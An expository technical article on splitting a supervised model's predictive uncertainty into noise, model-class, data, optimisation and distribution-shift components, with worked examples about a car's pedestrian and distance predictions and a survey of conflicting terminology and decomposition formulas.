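# Splitting a supervised model's predictive uncertainty into data, model-choice and optimisation parts, and what each part means for safety

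## Where a prediction's uncertainty comes from

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with known answers, such as labelled photographs, and then predicts the answer for a new case, often as a probability. Predictive uncertainty is how much doubt remains about the answer after the prediction is made. Researchers usually divide it into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the process behind them. Accidents prompted much of the interest in this division. Kendall and Gal (2017) began *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with the first death involving a driver-assistance system, which happened in May 2016 when the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argued that the car might have made a better decision if the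 software had assigned a high uncertainty to that prediction.

Suppose a car's front camera picks up an upright shape beside a dark road, and the software outputs "pedestrian, 0.6". It could produce that number for quite different reasons.

Several things could lead a model to give a 0.6 probability that a night image shows a person. The image may be foggy. If six in ten foggy images like this one contain a person and four in ten a signpost, then 0.6 is the right answer, and no software working from this image could improve on it. On a clear night, the model may be too simple for the job. If it uses a shape's height and brightness but not its outline, it will give every tall pale shape 0.6. Or the model may be flexible enough, but the training set held only ten images of tall shapes at night, six of which happened to show people. Another ten might have led to 0.9. Finally, the data may have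 been plentiful, but the training run, which starts from random numbers, ended at a solution that is poor on night images. The same run from a different start would give 0.95.

The right response to the 0.6 depends on where it came from, which cannot be determined from the number alone. If the cause is fog, a better sensor would help, but more night images would not. Those images would help if the training data had too few of them, but would do almost nothing for a model that cannot represent outlines. If the cause is an unlucky training run, retraining several times and averaging the results would help. When none of this is possible on the road, the car can slow down or hand the case to the driver (deferral).

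### The supervised setting

Stating the four cases exactly takes some notation, which here mostly follows Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. Let $x$ be an input (the image) and $y$ the outcome (person or no person). An unknown joint distribution $P$ generates pairs $(x,y)$. For each input it fixes a true conditional distribution $p(y\mid x)$, the frequencies of the outcomes among all cases with exactly that input. The training set consists of $N$ pairs, which the theory takes to be independent draws from $P$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known, and the risk of a predictor $h$ is its average loss over $P$:

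$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

If $h$ may be any function whatever, the one with the lowest risk is the Bayes predictor. (Despite the name, it involves no prior beliefs and no updating.) In practice a developer first picks a model family, such as linear models or neural networks of a certain size, and the functions that this family can represent make up the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. Somewhere in $\mathcal{H}$ sits a best model, the member with the lowest risk. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody has $P$, so training works with the average loss on the training set instead. This is empirical risk minimisation:

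$$\hat h_N \in \arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

For linear regression, a computer can solve this exactly. Huang and colleagues point out that it cannot do so for deep networks, because the training loss has many separate low points and quite different weights can represent the same function. Instead, an optimiser starts from random weights, moves them step by step in the direction that lowers the loss, and returns some model $\hat h_{N,\gamma}$. Here $\gamma$ stands for everything random in the run: the starting weights, the order of the examples, and sometimes when training stops. The computer generates these choices from a number called the random seed, so training on the same data with a different seed yields a different network.

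In the fog case, the Bayes predictor itself outputs 0.6. In the other three cases, it would output a value close to 0 or 1, but the trained model outputs something different.

The choice of loss matters because some losses reward false confidence. A proper loss is one whose average is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) showed that two losses already common in neural-network training are proper. Log loss is $-\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Squared loss, or the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1. Suppose the true probability that a pedestrian is present is 0.6. A model that outputs 0.6 has an average log loss of 0.67 and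 an average squared loss of 0.24, while one that outputs 0.9 has 0.98 and 0.33. Absolute difference is not a proper loss. Its average is 0.48 for an output of 0.6 but only 0.40 for an output of 1.0, so training on it would push the model towards certainty even though the outcome is uncertain.

Even a forecast that gives the true probabilities has an average log loss of 0.67. No predictor using only these inputs can achieve a lower average, which measures the noise in the problem on the log scale. When the outcome is a quantity such as distance, the single number that minimises expected squared loss is the mean of $p(y\mid x)$, which gives no information about the spread. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore gave their networks two outputs, a mean and a variance, and trained both with log loss.

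### Aleatoric and epistemic

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces both terms to histories of probability, where "aleatoric" referred to probability as the stable frequency of an event and "epistemic" to probability as a degree of belief. Risk analysts and engineers later applied the terms to the uncertainty in their models.

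The standard reference in engineering is Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), a paper on the reliability of structures. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. They give two reasons for the distinction. It shows where further work could reduce uncertainty and, more importantly for safety, epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps of the same make. Each fails on demand with probability 9% if the make has a design flaw and 1% if it doesn't. Nobody has looked for the flaw, and it is as likely present as absent, so each pump has a 5% chance of failing. An engineer who treats the failures as independent would put the chance of losing both pumps at 0.25%. But the flaw is in both pumps or in neither,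 so the correct figure is the average of 0.01² and 0.09², which is 0.41%. The failures of two cameras that run the same neural network are dependent for the same reason, because uncertainty about the network applies to both.

If the criterion depends on what the modeller can foresee, then whether uncertainty is labelled aleatory or epistemic depends on the model. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, an expert panel's review of a method for estimating earthquake hazard, gives an example. An analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as random events with a constant rate, or as the product of an uncertain number of faults with uncertain positions and stresses. Total uncertainty about future shaking is about the same in both models, but the epistemic share is much larger in the fault model. The panel also noted that the label need not affect a decision. A rational person should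 bet the same way on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, and after it with the coin still covered, when the uncertainty is epistemic. This no longer holds if the person can look at the coin before betting.

For supervised learning, Gruber and colleagues remove most of the ambiguity by fixing the inputs. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of $y$ given the particular $x$ on hand, and count everything else as epistemic. The inputs matter because a die roll that is random to someone at the table would be predictable to someone who had measured the die's starting position and every rotation. Similarly, adding a thermal camera to the car removes part of the fog's aleatoric uncertainty, though it also gives the model a new kind of image to learn from. Some randomness would remain whatever sensors were added. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder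 and Ubiali (2026) give the example of radioactive decay, which is random by physical law in standard quantum mechanics.

"Epistemic" took on a narrower meaning in machine learning. Earlier writers used it to cover missing variables, missing expert knowledge and the wrong class of model. Kendall and Gal, whose paper did much to spread the aleatoric-epistemic distinction in deep learning, defined epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty in the model's parameters, which enough data would eliminate. Gruber and colleagues attribute the change to the flexibility of deep networks, which led researchers to assume that the hypothesis class contains the truth. The four-way pedestrian example does not fit the narrow definition well, because more night images do not fix a model that is too simple. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) rejects the definition outright.

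### Distributions over predictions

A single probability cannot carry the distinction. Picture five plausible models that output 0.58, 0.61, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.59 for the shape by the road, and another five that output 0.95, 0.20, 0.90, 0.15 and 0.80. Both groups average 0.60. The tight group suggests an outcome that is open whichever model is right, and the scattered group suggests that the data have not settled which model is right. A second-order distribution keeps this information: it is a probability distribution over possible predictive distributions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, a paper critical of current estimates of epistemic uncertainty, write the prediction that comes out of it as an average,

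$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,q(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $q$ for the weight given to each setting of them. The spread among the predictions before averaging is the disagreement, and many papers report it as the epistemic uncertainty. Three ways of obtaining $q$ come up again and again.

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, often a simple Gaussian. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of weights that make the training data likely and lowers that of the rest. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, is the second-order distribution, and the network predicts by averaging over it. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for networks of useful size, so developers either draw samples from it, which takes a lot of computation, or fit a simpler distribution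 to it. Either approximation introduces its own errors.

Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation of this kind that takes little compute. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step to keep it from fitting the training set too closely. Developers normally turn it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on, ran the same input through the network many times and treated the varying outputs as samples from an approximate posterior. They tested this on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, predicting a value far outside the range of the data. An ordinary dropout network gave an absurd value with full confidence. With dropout left on, the value was still absurd, but the wide spread of outputs indicated that it was highly uncertain.

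A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks, without using a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks by default, each on the whole training set, with its own random start and its own random ordering of the examples. They also tried bagging, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, but it made results worse; a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Training every network on the same data improved the predictions, but it also means disagreement between the networks doesn't measure how different the predictions would have been with other data.

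### Conflicting names

Much of this literature uses the phrases "data uncertainty" and "model uncertainty", and both can be misleading. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) uses "data uncertainty" for overlap between classes, the classification counterpart of noise, and Haußmann and colleagues likewise use it as a synonym for aleatoric uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues use it for the effect of having drawn one training set and not another, which is epistemic. Brando, Serra and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary for safety work, and in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty* (2023) they found a third use, for inputs unlike the training data. An engineer who reads that data uncertainty is high and orders more data may therefore be right to do so or may be wasting money, depending on which meaning was intended.

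Papers also disagree about what "model uncertainty" means. Kendall and Gal use it for all the epistemic uncertainty they consider, and so do Haußmann and colleagues. Malinin and Gales, in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), also equate it with epistemic uncertainty, but they define it as uncertainty in estimating the parameters and treat uncertainty from unfamiliar inputs separately, as "distributional uncertainty". Jiménez and colleagues use it only for systematic error, which comes from the choice of model class and from the way training pulls models away from the best one in that class. The claim that model uncertainty shrinks with more data is therefore true almost by definition for Malinin and Gales, but false for Jiménez and colleagues whenever the class is too narrow. The word "model" is part of the problem, because physicists and machine-learning researchers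 differ over what it refers to, as the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) observes. In machine learning it usually means the trained function or the class of functions, because researchers have little insight into the process that produced the data, such as a set of cat and dog photographs.

From here on each source of uncertainty has one name.

| Term | Meaning | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
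| Noise | The spread of outcomes that remains, given the available inputs, even for someone who knows $p(y\mid x)$ | Aleatoric uncertainty; "data uncertainty" (Haußmann and colleagues) |
| Approximation error | The gap between the best model in the hypothesis class and the Bayes predictor | Part of "model uncertainty" (Jiménez and colleagues); misspecification |
| Estimation bias | The systematic gap between the average trained model and the best model in the class | Part of "model uncertainty" (Jiménez and colleagues) |
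| Training-sample variation | How much predictions would change with another training set from the same source | "Data uncertainty" (Jiménez and colleagues); "data variability" (Huang and colleagues) |
| Procedural variation | How much predictions change between training runs on the same data | "Procedural variability" (Huang and colleagues); "training variability" (Haußmann and colleagues) |
| Optimisation error | The gap in risk between the model that training returns and the model that best fits the training data | Often merged with procedural variation |
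| Distribution shift | A difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those met in use | "Distributional uncertainty" (Jiménez and colleagues); "domain uncertainty" (Brando and colleagues) |

Epistemic uncertainty covers everything from approximation error down to optimisation error. Jiménez et al. and Haußmann et al. also include distribution shift. Shift needs separate treatment, though, because the definitions in the other rows assume that the data in training and in use come from the same $P$, which is not true under shift.

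Estimation bias most often comes from regularisation, a penalty during training that favours simpler functions. The penalty makes the trained model vary less from one training sample to the next, but it also moves the average model away from the best one in the class. Procedural variation and optimisation error are easy to confuse because both arise in the training run. Two runs can fit the training set equally well but give different predictions for the shape by the road, which is procedural variation. Optimisation error can be large even when runs with different seeds give identical predictions, because they can all stop at the same mediocre solution.

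## The formulas that separate the sources

Most of the sources named so far are gaps between one predictor and another. For squared loss at a single input, the sizes of these gaps and the noise add up exactly to the expected error. Suppose the car's software also estimates the distance, in metres, to the shape by the road. Among all cases with one particular image, the true distances $y$ have mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The variance is the noise, and the Bayes predictor outputs $m$. For the same image, a trained network outputs a number $f$, which depends on the training set $D$ and the random choices $\gamma$ in the training run. Let $\bar f_D$ be the average of $f$ over all possible runs on one training set, and let $\bar f$ be the average of $\bar f_D$ over all training sets of the same size.

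### Squared error at one input

The error on a new outcome is the sum of four steps:

$$y-f=(y-m)+(m-\bar f)+(\bar f-\bar f_D)+(\bar f_D-f).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives four squares and six products of two different steps, and all six products average to zero. Three of them contain $y-m$, which averages to zero and is independent of anything that happened in training. Two more contain $m-\bar f$, a fixed number, multiplied by a step that averages to zero. In the last product, $\bar f-\bar f_D$ is fixed once the training set is fixed, while $\bar f_D-f$ averages to zero over the runs on that set. Only the squares remain:

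$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2]=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(m-\bar f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D(\bar f_D)}_{\text{training-sample variation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(f\mid D)]}_{\text{procedural variation}}.$$

The last two terms come from applying the law of total variance to the trained model's prediction. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) used that law in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training run, and Jiménez and colleagues combined it with the older split into noise, bias and variance.

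Suppose the true mean is 15 metres and the noise variance is 4. Training set A gives predictions of 10 and 12 under two seeds, training set B gives 14 and 16, and there are no other training sets or seeds. The average predictions are 11 for A and 15 for B, and the overall average is 13, so the squared bias is (15 − 13)² = 4. The averages for A and B each differ from 13 by 2, so training-sample variation is 2² = 4. Within each training set, the predictions differ from their average by 1, so procedural variation is 1² = 1. Adding the noise variance, squared bias, training-sample variation and procedural variation gives an expected squared error of 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13. A direct calculation gives the same total, since the four predictions miss 15 by 5, 3, 1 and 1, the squares of these average 9, and the noise adds 4.

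A developer normally has one training set. The disagreement between two networks trained on A would be 1, while the average reducible error is 9. The disagreement between two networks trained on B would also be 1. But the squared distance from the true mean averages 17 for the pair trained on A and 1 for the pair trained on B, so the developer can't tell from the disagreement which pair they have. The disagreement also can't reveal the bias, because adding 50 metres to every prediction would leave the differences between networks unchanged. Jiménez and colleagues point out that second-order distributions in general contain no information about the true distribution, so no measure computed from them can include the systematic error.

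Averaging several networks reduces the last term. Huang and colleagues showed that when $k$ networks train on the same data with independent seeds, the variance of their average is the training-sample variation plus $1/k$ of the procedural variation. In the example, averaging five networks lowers the reducible error from 9 to 8.2, and adding more networks cannot lower it below 8.

The formula that software computes in practice looks much the same, but it contains only the networks' own outputs. If network $\theta$ outputs a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a variance $s^2_\theta$, the variance of the combined prediction is

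$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[s^2_\theta]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mu_\theta).$$

Papers usually report the first term as the aleatoric uncertainty and the second as the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose both networks trained on A output the correct noise variance, 4. The formula then gives a total variance of 4 + 1 = 5. But the networks' averaged prediction, 11, is 4 metres off, so its expected squared error is 4 + 16 = 20. The law of total variance splits the spread of the combined prediction exactly, but the 4-metre error doesn't affect that spread.

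### Entropy and other losses

When the outcome is a class, such as person or no person, most papers use entropy in place of variance. The entropy of a predictive distribution $q$ is $H(q)=-\sum_y q(y)\log_2 q(y)$, in bits. It is the average log loss a model would have if outcomes followed its own prediction. A probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit and certainty has an entropy of 0. If $\bar q$ is the average of the networks' predictions $q_\theta$, then

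$$\underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{total entropy}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(q_\theta)]}_{\text{average entropy}}+\underbrace{I(\hat y;\theta)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Mutual information is the average drop in the prediction's entropy from learning which network is correct. It is zero when all the networks output the same distribution.

If two networks output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is about 0.53 bits. If both networks output 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is average entropy and the disagreement is 0. The split does not identify the cause in either case. The first pair may disagree because they had different seeds or because they were trained on different data. The second pair may agree because the image is foggy or because neither network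 can represent outlines.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces this split to Gal's 2016 thesis and explains why it can rank cases differently from variance. Two networks that output 0.4 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.01, as do two that output 0.8 and 1.0. But the mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 for the second, because log loss changes faster near 0 and 1 than in the middle. A car that handed over to the driver whenever mutual information exceeded 0.05 bits would do so only for the second pair, whereas a variance threshold would treat both pairs the same.

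Later papers proposed further measures of disagreement built on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra average log loss from predicting one distribution when outcomes follow another. One averages the divergence over every pair of networks. Alamri and colleagues point out that this measure has a practical weakness because it is infinite whenever one network gives a class zero probability and another does not. For example, if two networks give three classes the probabilities (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), their pairwise divergence is infinite, while their mutual information is only 0.19 bits.

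Like the variance formula for ensembles, the entropy split leaves out the truth. Log loss also has a split that includes it, like 4 + 4 + 4 + 1. *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) proves that expected loss equals noise plus bias plus variance for every strictly proper loss, meaning one whose average only the true probabilities minimise. The proof assumes little beyond finite expectations. The loss determines the centre from which we measure bias and variance. For squared loss, the centre is the ordinary average of the predictions. For log loss with two classes, we average the logarithms of the odds instead. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to odds of 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so their centre has odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If the true probability is 0.75, the bias is zero and the whole excess loss of 0.16 bits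 is variance. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities themselves and would still output 0.70, so its answer can be wrong even when the bias under log loss is zero.

### Excess risk is not bias plus variance

Learning theory divides the shortfall differently. It starts from the excess risk, the amount by which a trained model's risk exceeds that of the Bayes predictor, taken over all inputs. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), wrote it as three terms. Write $h_B$ for the Bayes predictor and $h_{\mathcal H}$ for the best model in the class. With $\hat h_N$ (the best fit to the training set) and $\hat h_{N,\gamma}$ (the model that training returns) as before,

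$$R(\hat h_{N,\gamma})-R(h_B)=\underbrace{R(\hat h_{N,\gamma})-R(\hat h_N)}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h_N)-R(h_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{R(h_{\mathcal H})-R(h_B)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

The last two terms are much older. Bottou and Bousquet added the first, the optimisation error, because fitting a large training set exactly takes a lot of computing time, and the training loss is only an estimate of the risk. A larger class lowers the approximation error but typically raises the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process. Stopping the optimiser early raises the optimisation error but leaves time for more examples, which can lower the total error when time is scarcer than data. In their analysis of four gradient methods, under assumptions that include a linear model, the methods that update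 on one example at a time were the worst at minimising the training loss but the best at lowering the risk within a fixed time. The optimisation term can be negative, since the model that training returns may do better on new cases than the one that fits the training set best.

The three terms resemble bias and variance, and textbooks have often equated the two sets of terms. The overview *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) states that statisticians call the estimation error the variance and the approximation error the bias. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) showed that this equivalence does not hold in general.

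For example, suppose there are three equally common inputs, left, middle and right, with true values 0, 1 and 2 and no noise. The hypothesis class contains only functions with a single step, so a model must give the middle input the same value as one of its neighbours. The two best models output (0, 1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 2). Each has an average squared error of 0.167, which is the approximation error because no single-step function does better. Suppose also that half of all training sets lead to the first model and half to the second. Training then always returns a best model in the class, so the estimation and optimisation errors are both zero.

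The bias and variance differ from the approximation and estimation errors. The average of the two models outputs 0.25, 1 and 1.75. Its squared distance from the truth, the bias term, is 0.042, a quarter of the approximation error. The two models' average squared distance from their own average, the variance, is 0.125, although the estimation error is zero. The total is the same under both decompositions, since 0.042 + 0.125 = 0.167. Anyone who attributed the variance to limited data would collect more data needlessly, because both models are already as good as the class allows.

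Brown and Ali's theorem gives the exact relation. In expectation over training sets,

$$\text{bias}=\text{approximation error}+\text{estimation bias},$$
$$\text{variance}=\text{optimisation error}+\text{estimation variance}.$$

Estimation bias is the risk of the average model minus the risk of the best model in the class. Estimation variance is the expected risk of the best fit to the training set minus the risk of the average model. They add up to the expected estimation error, so limited data contributes to both bias and variance. In the three-input case they are −0.125 and +0.125 and cancel out. The estimation bias can be negative because the average of two single-step functions has two steps, which puts it outside the class. If the class contains all averages of its members, as the class of linear models does, the estimation bias under squared loss cannot be negative. For ordinary least-squares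 regression, it is zero and the textbook equation holds.

The average of several neural networks, however, may not be a function that one network of the same size can represent. A deep ensemble may therefore beat the best single network in its class, just as the average model above beats every single-step function. For the same reason, low bias is poor evidence that the class is rich enough. Brown and Ali grew decision trees of increasing depth on a synthetic problem and found that the bias fell to zero beyond depth six while the approximation error stayed above zero.

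### Gaps between predictions

Risks are averages over inputs, whereas a car has to deal with one image at a time. Huang and colleagues therefore define their three gaps between predictions at a given input. They use two idealised predictors as stepping stones. One, $\bar h_N$, averages over endlessly many runs on the actual training set. The other, $h_\infty$, is what $\bar h_N$ would approach if the training set grew without limit. The total gap from the Bayes predictor is then

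$$\hat h_{N,\gamma}-h_B=\underbrace{(\hat h_{N,\gamma}-\bar h_N)}_{\text{procedural}}+\underbrace{(\bar h_N-h_\infty)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{(h_\infty-h_B)}_{\text{model approximation}}.$$

In the distance example, suppose that unlimited data would bring the run-averaged prediction to 14 metres. For the network that output 10, the gaps are then −1, −3 and −1, which add up to its full error of −5. For the network that output 16, the gaps are +1, +1 and −1, which add up to its error of +1.

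The data gap is −3 for training set A and +1 for B, so the mean of the squares is 5, compared with 4 for the training-sample variation calculated earlier. The mean is higher because training sets of this size give predictions that are 1 metre lower on average than unlimited data would. That metre is part of the bias in the four-part sum, but Huang and colleagues include it in the data gap. Someone comparing two published figures for "data uncertainty" would need to know which convention each follows.

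The choice of intermediate predictors also affects which gap includes the error from a poor optimiser. In their 2021 draft, Huang and colleagues measured the procedural gap from the model that best fits the training set, so the gap would be large if every run stopped at the same mediocre solution. In the 2023 version, they measured it from the average over runs, so in the same case it would be zero and the error would move into the other two gaps. The draft's variance formula also required the average procedural gap to be the same for every training set, an assumption they later called too restrictive. The 2023 framework doesn't need that assumption, and it supports a method for cancelling procedural variation with one extra network.

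Haußmann and colleagues return to the best fit as the reference point and add a fourth gap for distribution shift. They measure each gap as a distance between distributions. Distances are never negative, so the gaps cannot cancel and need not add up to the total error. For example, the network that output 16 has three gaps of size 1, but its prediction is 1 metre off. Haußmann and colleagues present the split as conceptual and warn that it is "not strictly separable in practice", since a change in the training data can also make optimisation easier or harder.

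### One expected risk with a grounding term

With variance, entropy and several divergences on offer, researchers have argued over which is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues answer that the measure follows from the choice of model and loss. They derive the common ones from a single quantity, subjective risk. Ordinary risk draws outcomes from the world and scores the model's prediction on them. Subjective risk draws outcomes from the model's own predictive distribution and scores the true distribution $p$ on them, so it is high when the model expects things that rarely happen. For log loss, its average over the networks is

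$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[-\sum_y q_\theta(y)\log_2 p(y)\Big]=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{grounding}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta\,\|\,\bar q)]}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(q_\theta)]}_{\text{average entropy}}.$$

The last two terms are the mutual information and average entropy of Gal's split. With squared loss on a quantity such as distance, they become the variance of the means and the average of the variances, as in the deep ensemble formula. Alamri and colleagues also show that the disagreement splits into a data part and a procedural part under any of these losses, which generalises the 4 + 1 split in the distance example. A deep ensemble gives only the procedural part.

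The first term, grounding, measures how far the averaged prediction lies from the truth. It contains $p$, so no model can compute it from its own predictions. Suppose two networks both output 0.1 for "pedestrian". Their disagreement is 0 and their average entropy is 0.47 bits, whatever the true probability is. The grounding term, however, is 0 if the true probability is 0.1 and 2.5 bits if it is 0.9. A developer can only tell these cases apart by comparing predictions with outcomes, and a single outcome does not give the true probability for its input.

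Alamri and colleagues acknowledge that the grounding term measures whether the outcomes the model predicts are realistic, not whether the model assigns probability to every outcome that can occur. If a network gives zero probability to a pedestrian where one is present in 5% of cases, its grounding term is only 0.07 bits, because "no pedestrian" is a realistic prediction. Its ordinary risk, the expected log loss, is infinite. A safety engineer who wants to catch missed hazards therefore needs the ordinary risk as well.

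Alamri and colleagues decline to call disagreement epistemic at all. Nothing in the formula refers to learning, so it cannot show that more data would make the disagreement smaller. They ask instead which resource would reduce an uncertainty: more data, a richer class or more computation. To answer this, they subtract the noise $H(p)$ from the subjective risk of a single model $q$:

$$\text{subjective risk gap}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\big(H(q)-H(p)\big).$$

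The bracket is negative when the model is more confident than the true distribution warrants. Averaged over inputs, both parts split along the same three steps that Bottou and Bousquet used: from the trained model to the best fit, from the best fit to the best model in the class, and from there to the truth. Grounding and the model's uncertainty can change in opposite directions at each step. When a model is overconfident, more data can make it both less certain and more accurate, as happened in the simulations. An engineer who expected "reducible" uncertainty to fall with more data would mistake this improvement for a failure.

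The total is less useful than its two parts because the parts can cancel out. If the true probability $p$ is 0.5, the total gap is zero for every model, even one that outputs 0.99. If $p$ is 0.7, a model that outputs 0.3 has the right entropy but the wrong prediction. Alamri and colleagues therefore advise reading grounding and uncertainty separately. This is fully possible only in simulations where $p$ is known.

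Wimmer and colleagues objected to mutual information in 2023, arguing that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same if every prediction shifts by the same amount. Mutual information fails this test, as the pairs 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.8 and 1.0, showed. Alamri and colleagues proved that only losses with constant curvature, such as squared loss, pass it. With two classes, though, these losses cap the grounding penalty, even for a model that gives substantial probability to something that never happens, while log loss does not. A developer therefore has to choose between passing the shift test and having an uncapped penalty, and the axioms alone don't determine which matters more for a given system.

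### Factorising the joint probability

Brando and colleagues took another route, with functional safety in mind: the engineering discipline of keeping a system's errors from causing harm. They wanted one expression that would hold for regression and classification alike and would contain every source. They started from the joint probability of a new input $x_*$ and its outcome $y_*$, given the training data $D$. The chain rule of probability writes any joint probability as the probability of one item times the probability of the other given the first. Averaging over possible models $M$ then yields

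$$p(x_*,y_*\mid D)=\underbrace{p(x_*\mid D)}_{\text{domain}}\int\underbrace{p(M\mid x_*,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}\;\underbrace{p(y_*\mid x_*,D,M)}_{\text{aleatoric}}\,dM.$$

The domain term is low for an input unlike the training data. The epistemic term describes the spread across the models that remain plausible, and the aleatoric term describes the spread of outcomes under one model. Brando and colleagues assume that measurement error in the inputs is negligible, so the formula omits it, but this is a strong assumption for a sensor with a dirty lens.

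They suggest diagnosing a problem by which kind of uncertainty dominates. If it is aleatoric, the inputs probably lack a relevant variable. If it is epistemic, the family of models may be too restrictive or biased. If it is domain uncertainty, conditions have probably changed since training. Their plots support keeping the domain term separate from the epistemic one. In a one-dimensional regression, an ensemble's members nearly agreed across a stretch with few data points, because the data on either side made the shape of the curve fairly clear. A monitor based only on disagreement would not have flagged that stretch.

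The epistemic term is harder to defend as a diagnosis because the choice of class, the limited data and the training run all enter through the single distribution $p(M\mid x_*,D)$, and the formula does not separate them. It also conditions on one training set, so in the distance example it would include the predictions 10 and 12 from set A but not the 14 and 16 from set B. The suggested reading can even give the opposite of the right diagnosis. A hundred straight lines, each fitted to thousands of points from a curve, would almost coincide, so the spread among the models would be close to zero even though the class is clearly too restrictive. When the spread is large, limited data or unstable training is often the more likely cause.

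The domain term appears because Brando and colleagues chose to factorise the joint probability of input and outcome. The car already has the image and needs $p(y_*\mid x_*,D)$, which is the integral without the domain term. An image's rarity does not determine how uncertain its outcome is, since an unusual image may show an unmistakable pedestrian. The term also does not depend on the outcome, so it stays the same when the meaning of familiar images changes.

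The formula also doesn't put the terms on a common scale, which makes "dominates" hard to define. For a continuous input, $p(x_*\mid D)$ is a density, so its value depends on the units. A density of 0.2 per metre is 0.002 per centimetre, so a change of units could make the domain term appear to dominate. The product can also hide the source of the uncertainty. With discrete inputs, a rare input of probability 0.01 paired with a likely outcome, to which the models give 0.9, scores 0.009. A common input of probability 0.9 gets the same score when paired with an outcome to which the models give 0.01, even though every model that contributed to the prediction gave that outcome a low probability.

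## Uncertainty from noise in the data

The noise term in the formulas above, $\sigma^2$ for squared loss and $H(p)$ for log loss, has several causes. Some outcomes are still open, as when a pedestrian at the kerb has not decided whether to cross. Often the outcome is already settled but the inputs lack the information to determine it, for example because a parked van hides most of the pedestrian (occlusion) or the car has no sensor that would pick up body heat. Measurement error also adds noise. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where repeating the measurement adds information but each reading is as noisy as the last. Labels can add noise too, because the people who label training images make mistakes and disagree with one another.

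### Noise depends on the inputs

Suppose a model predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed alone. At 50 km/h, 90% of stops are on dry roads, with a mean of 26 metres and a variance of 1. The other 10% are on wet roads, with a mean of 36 metres and a variance of 64. The overall mean is 27 metres. If $z$ is the state of the road, which the model doesn't have, the law of total variance gives

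$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,z)]}_{\text{noise left once } z \text{ is known}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,z])}_{\text{predictable from } z}=7.3+9=16.3.$$

With a wetness sensor, a model can learn the variation that contributed the 9, and the average noise falls to 7.3. Gruber and colleagues use this formula for omitted variables in general and for errors in the inputs. For input errors, $z$ is the clear scene and $x$ is a blurred image of it. If a blurred image is equally likely to show a shape at 10 metres or at 20, the blur alone adds a variance of 25.

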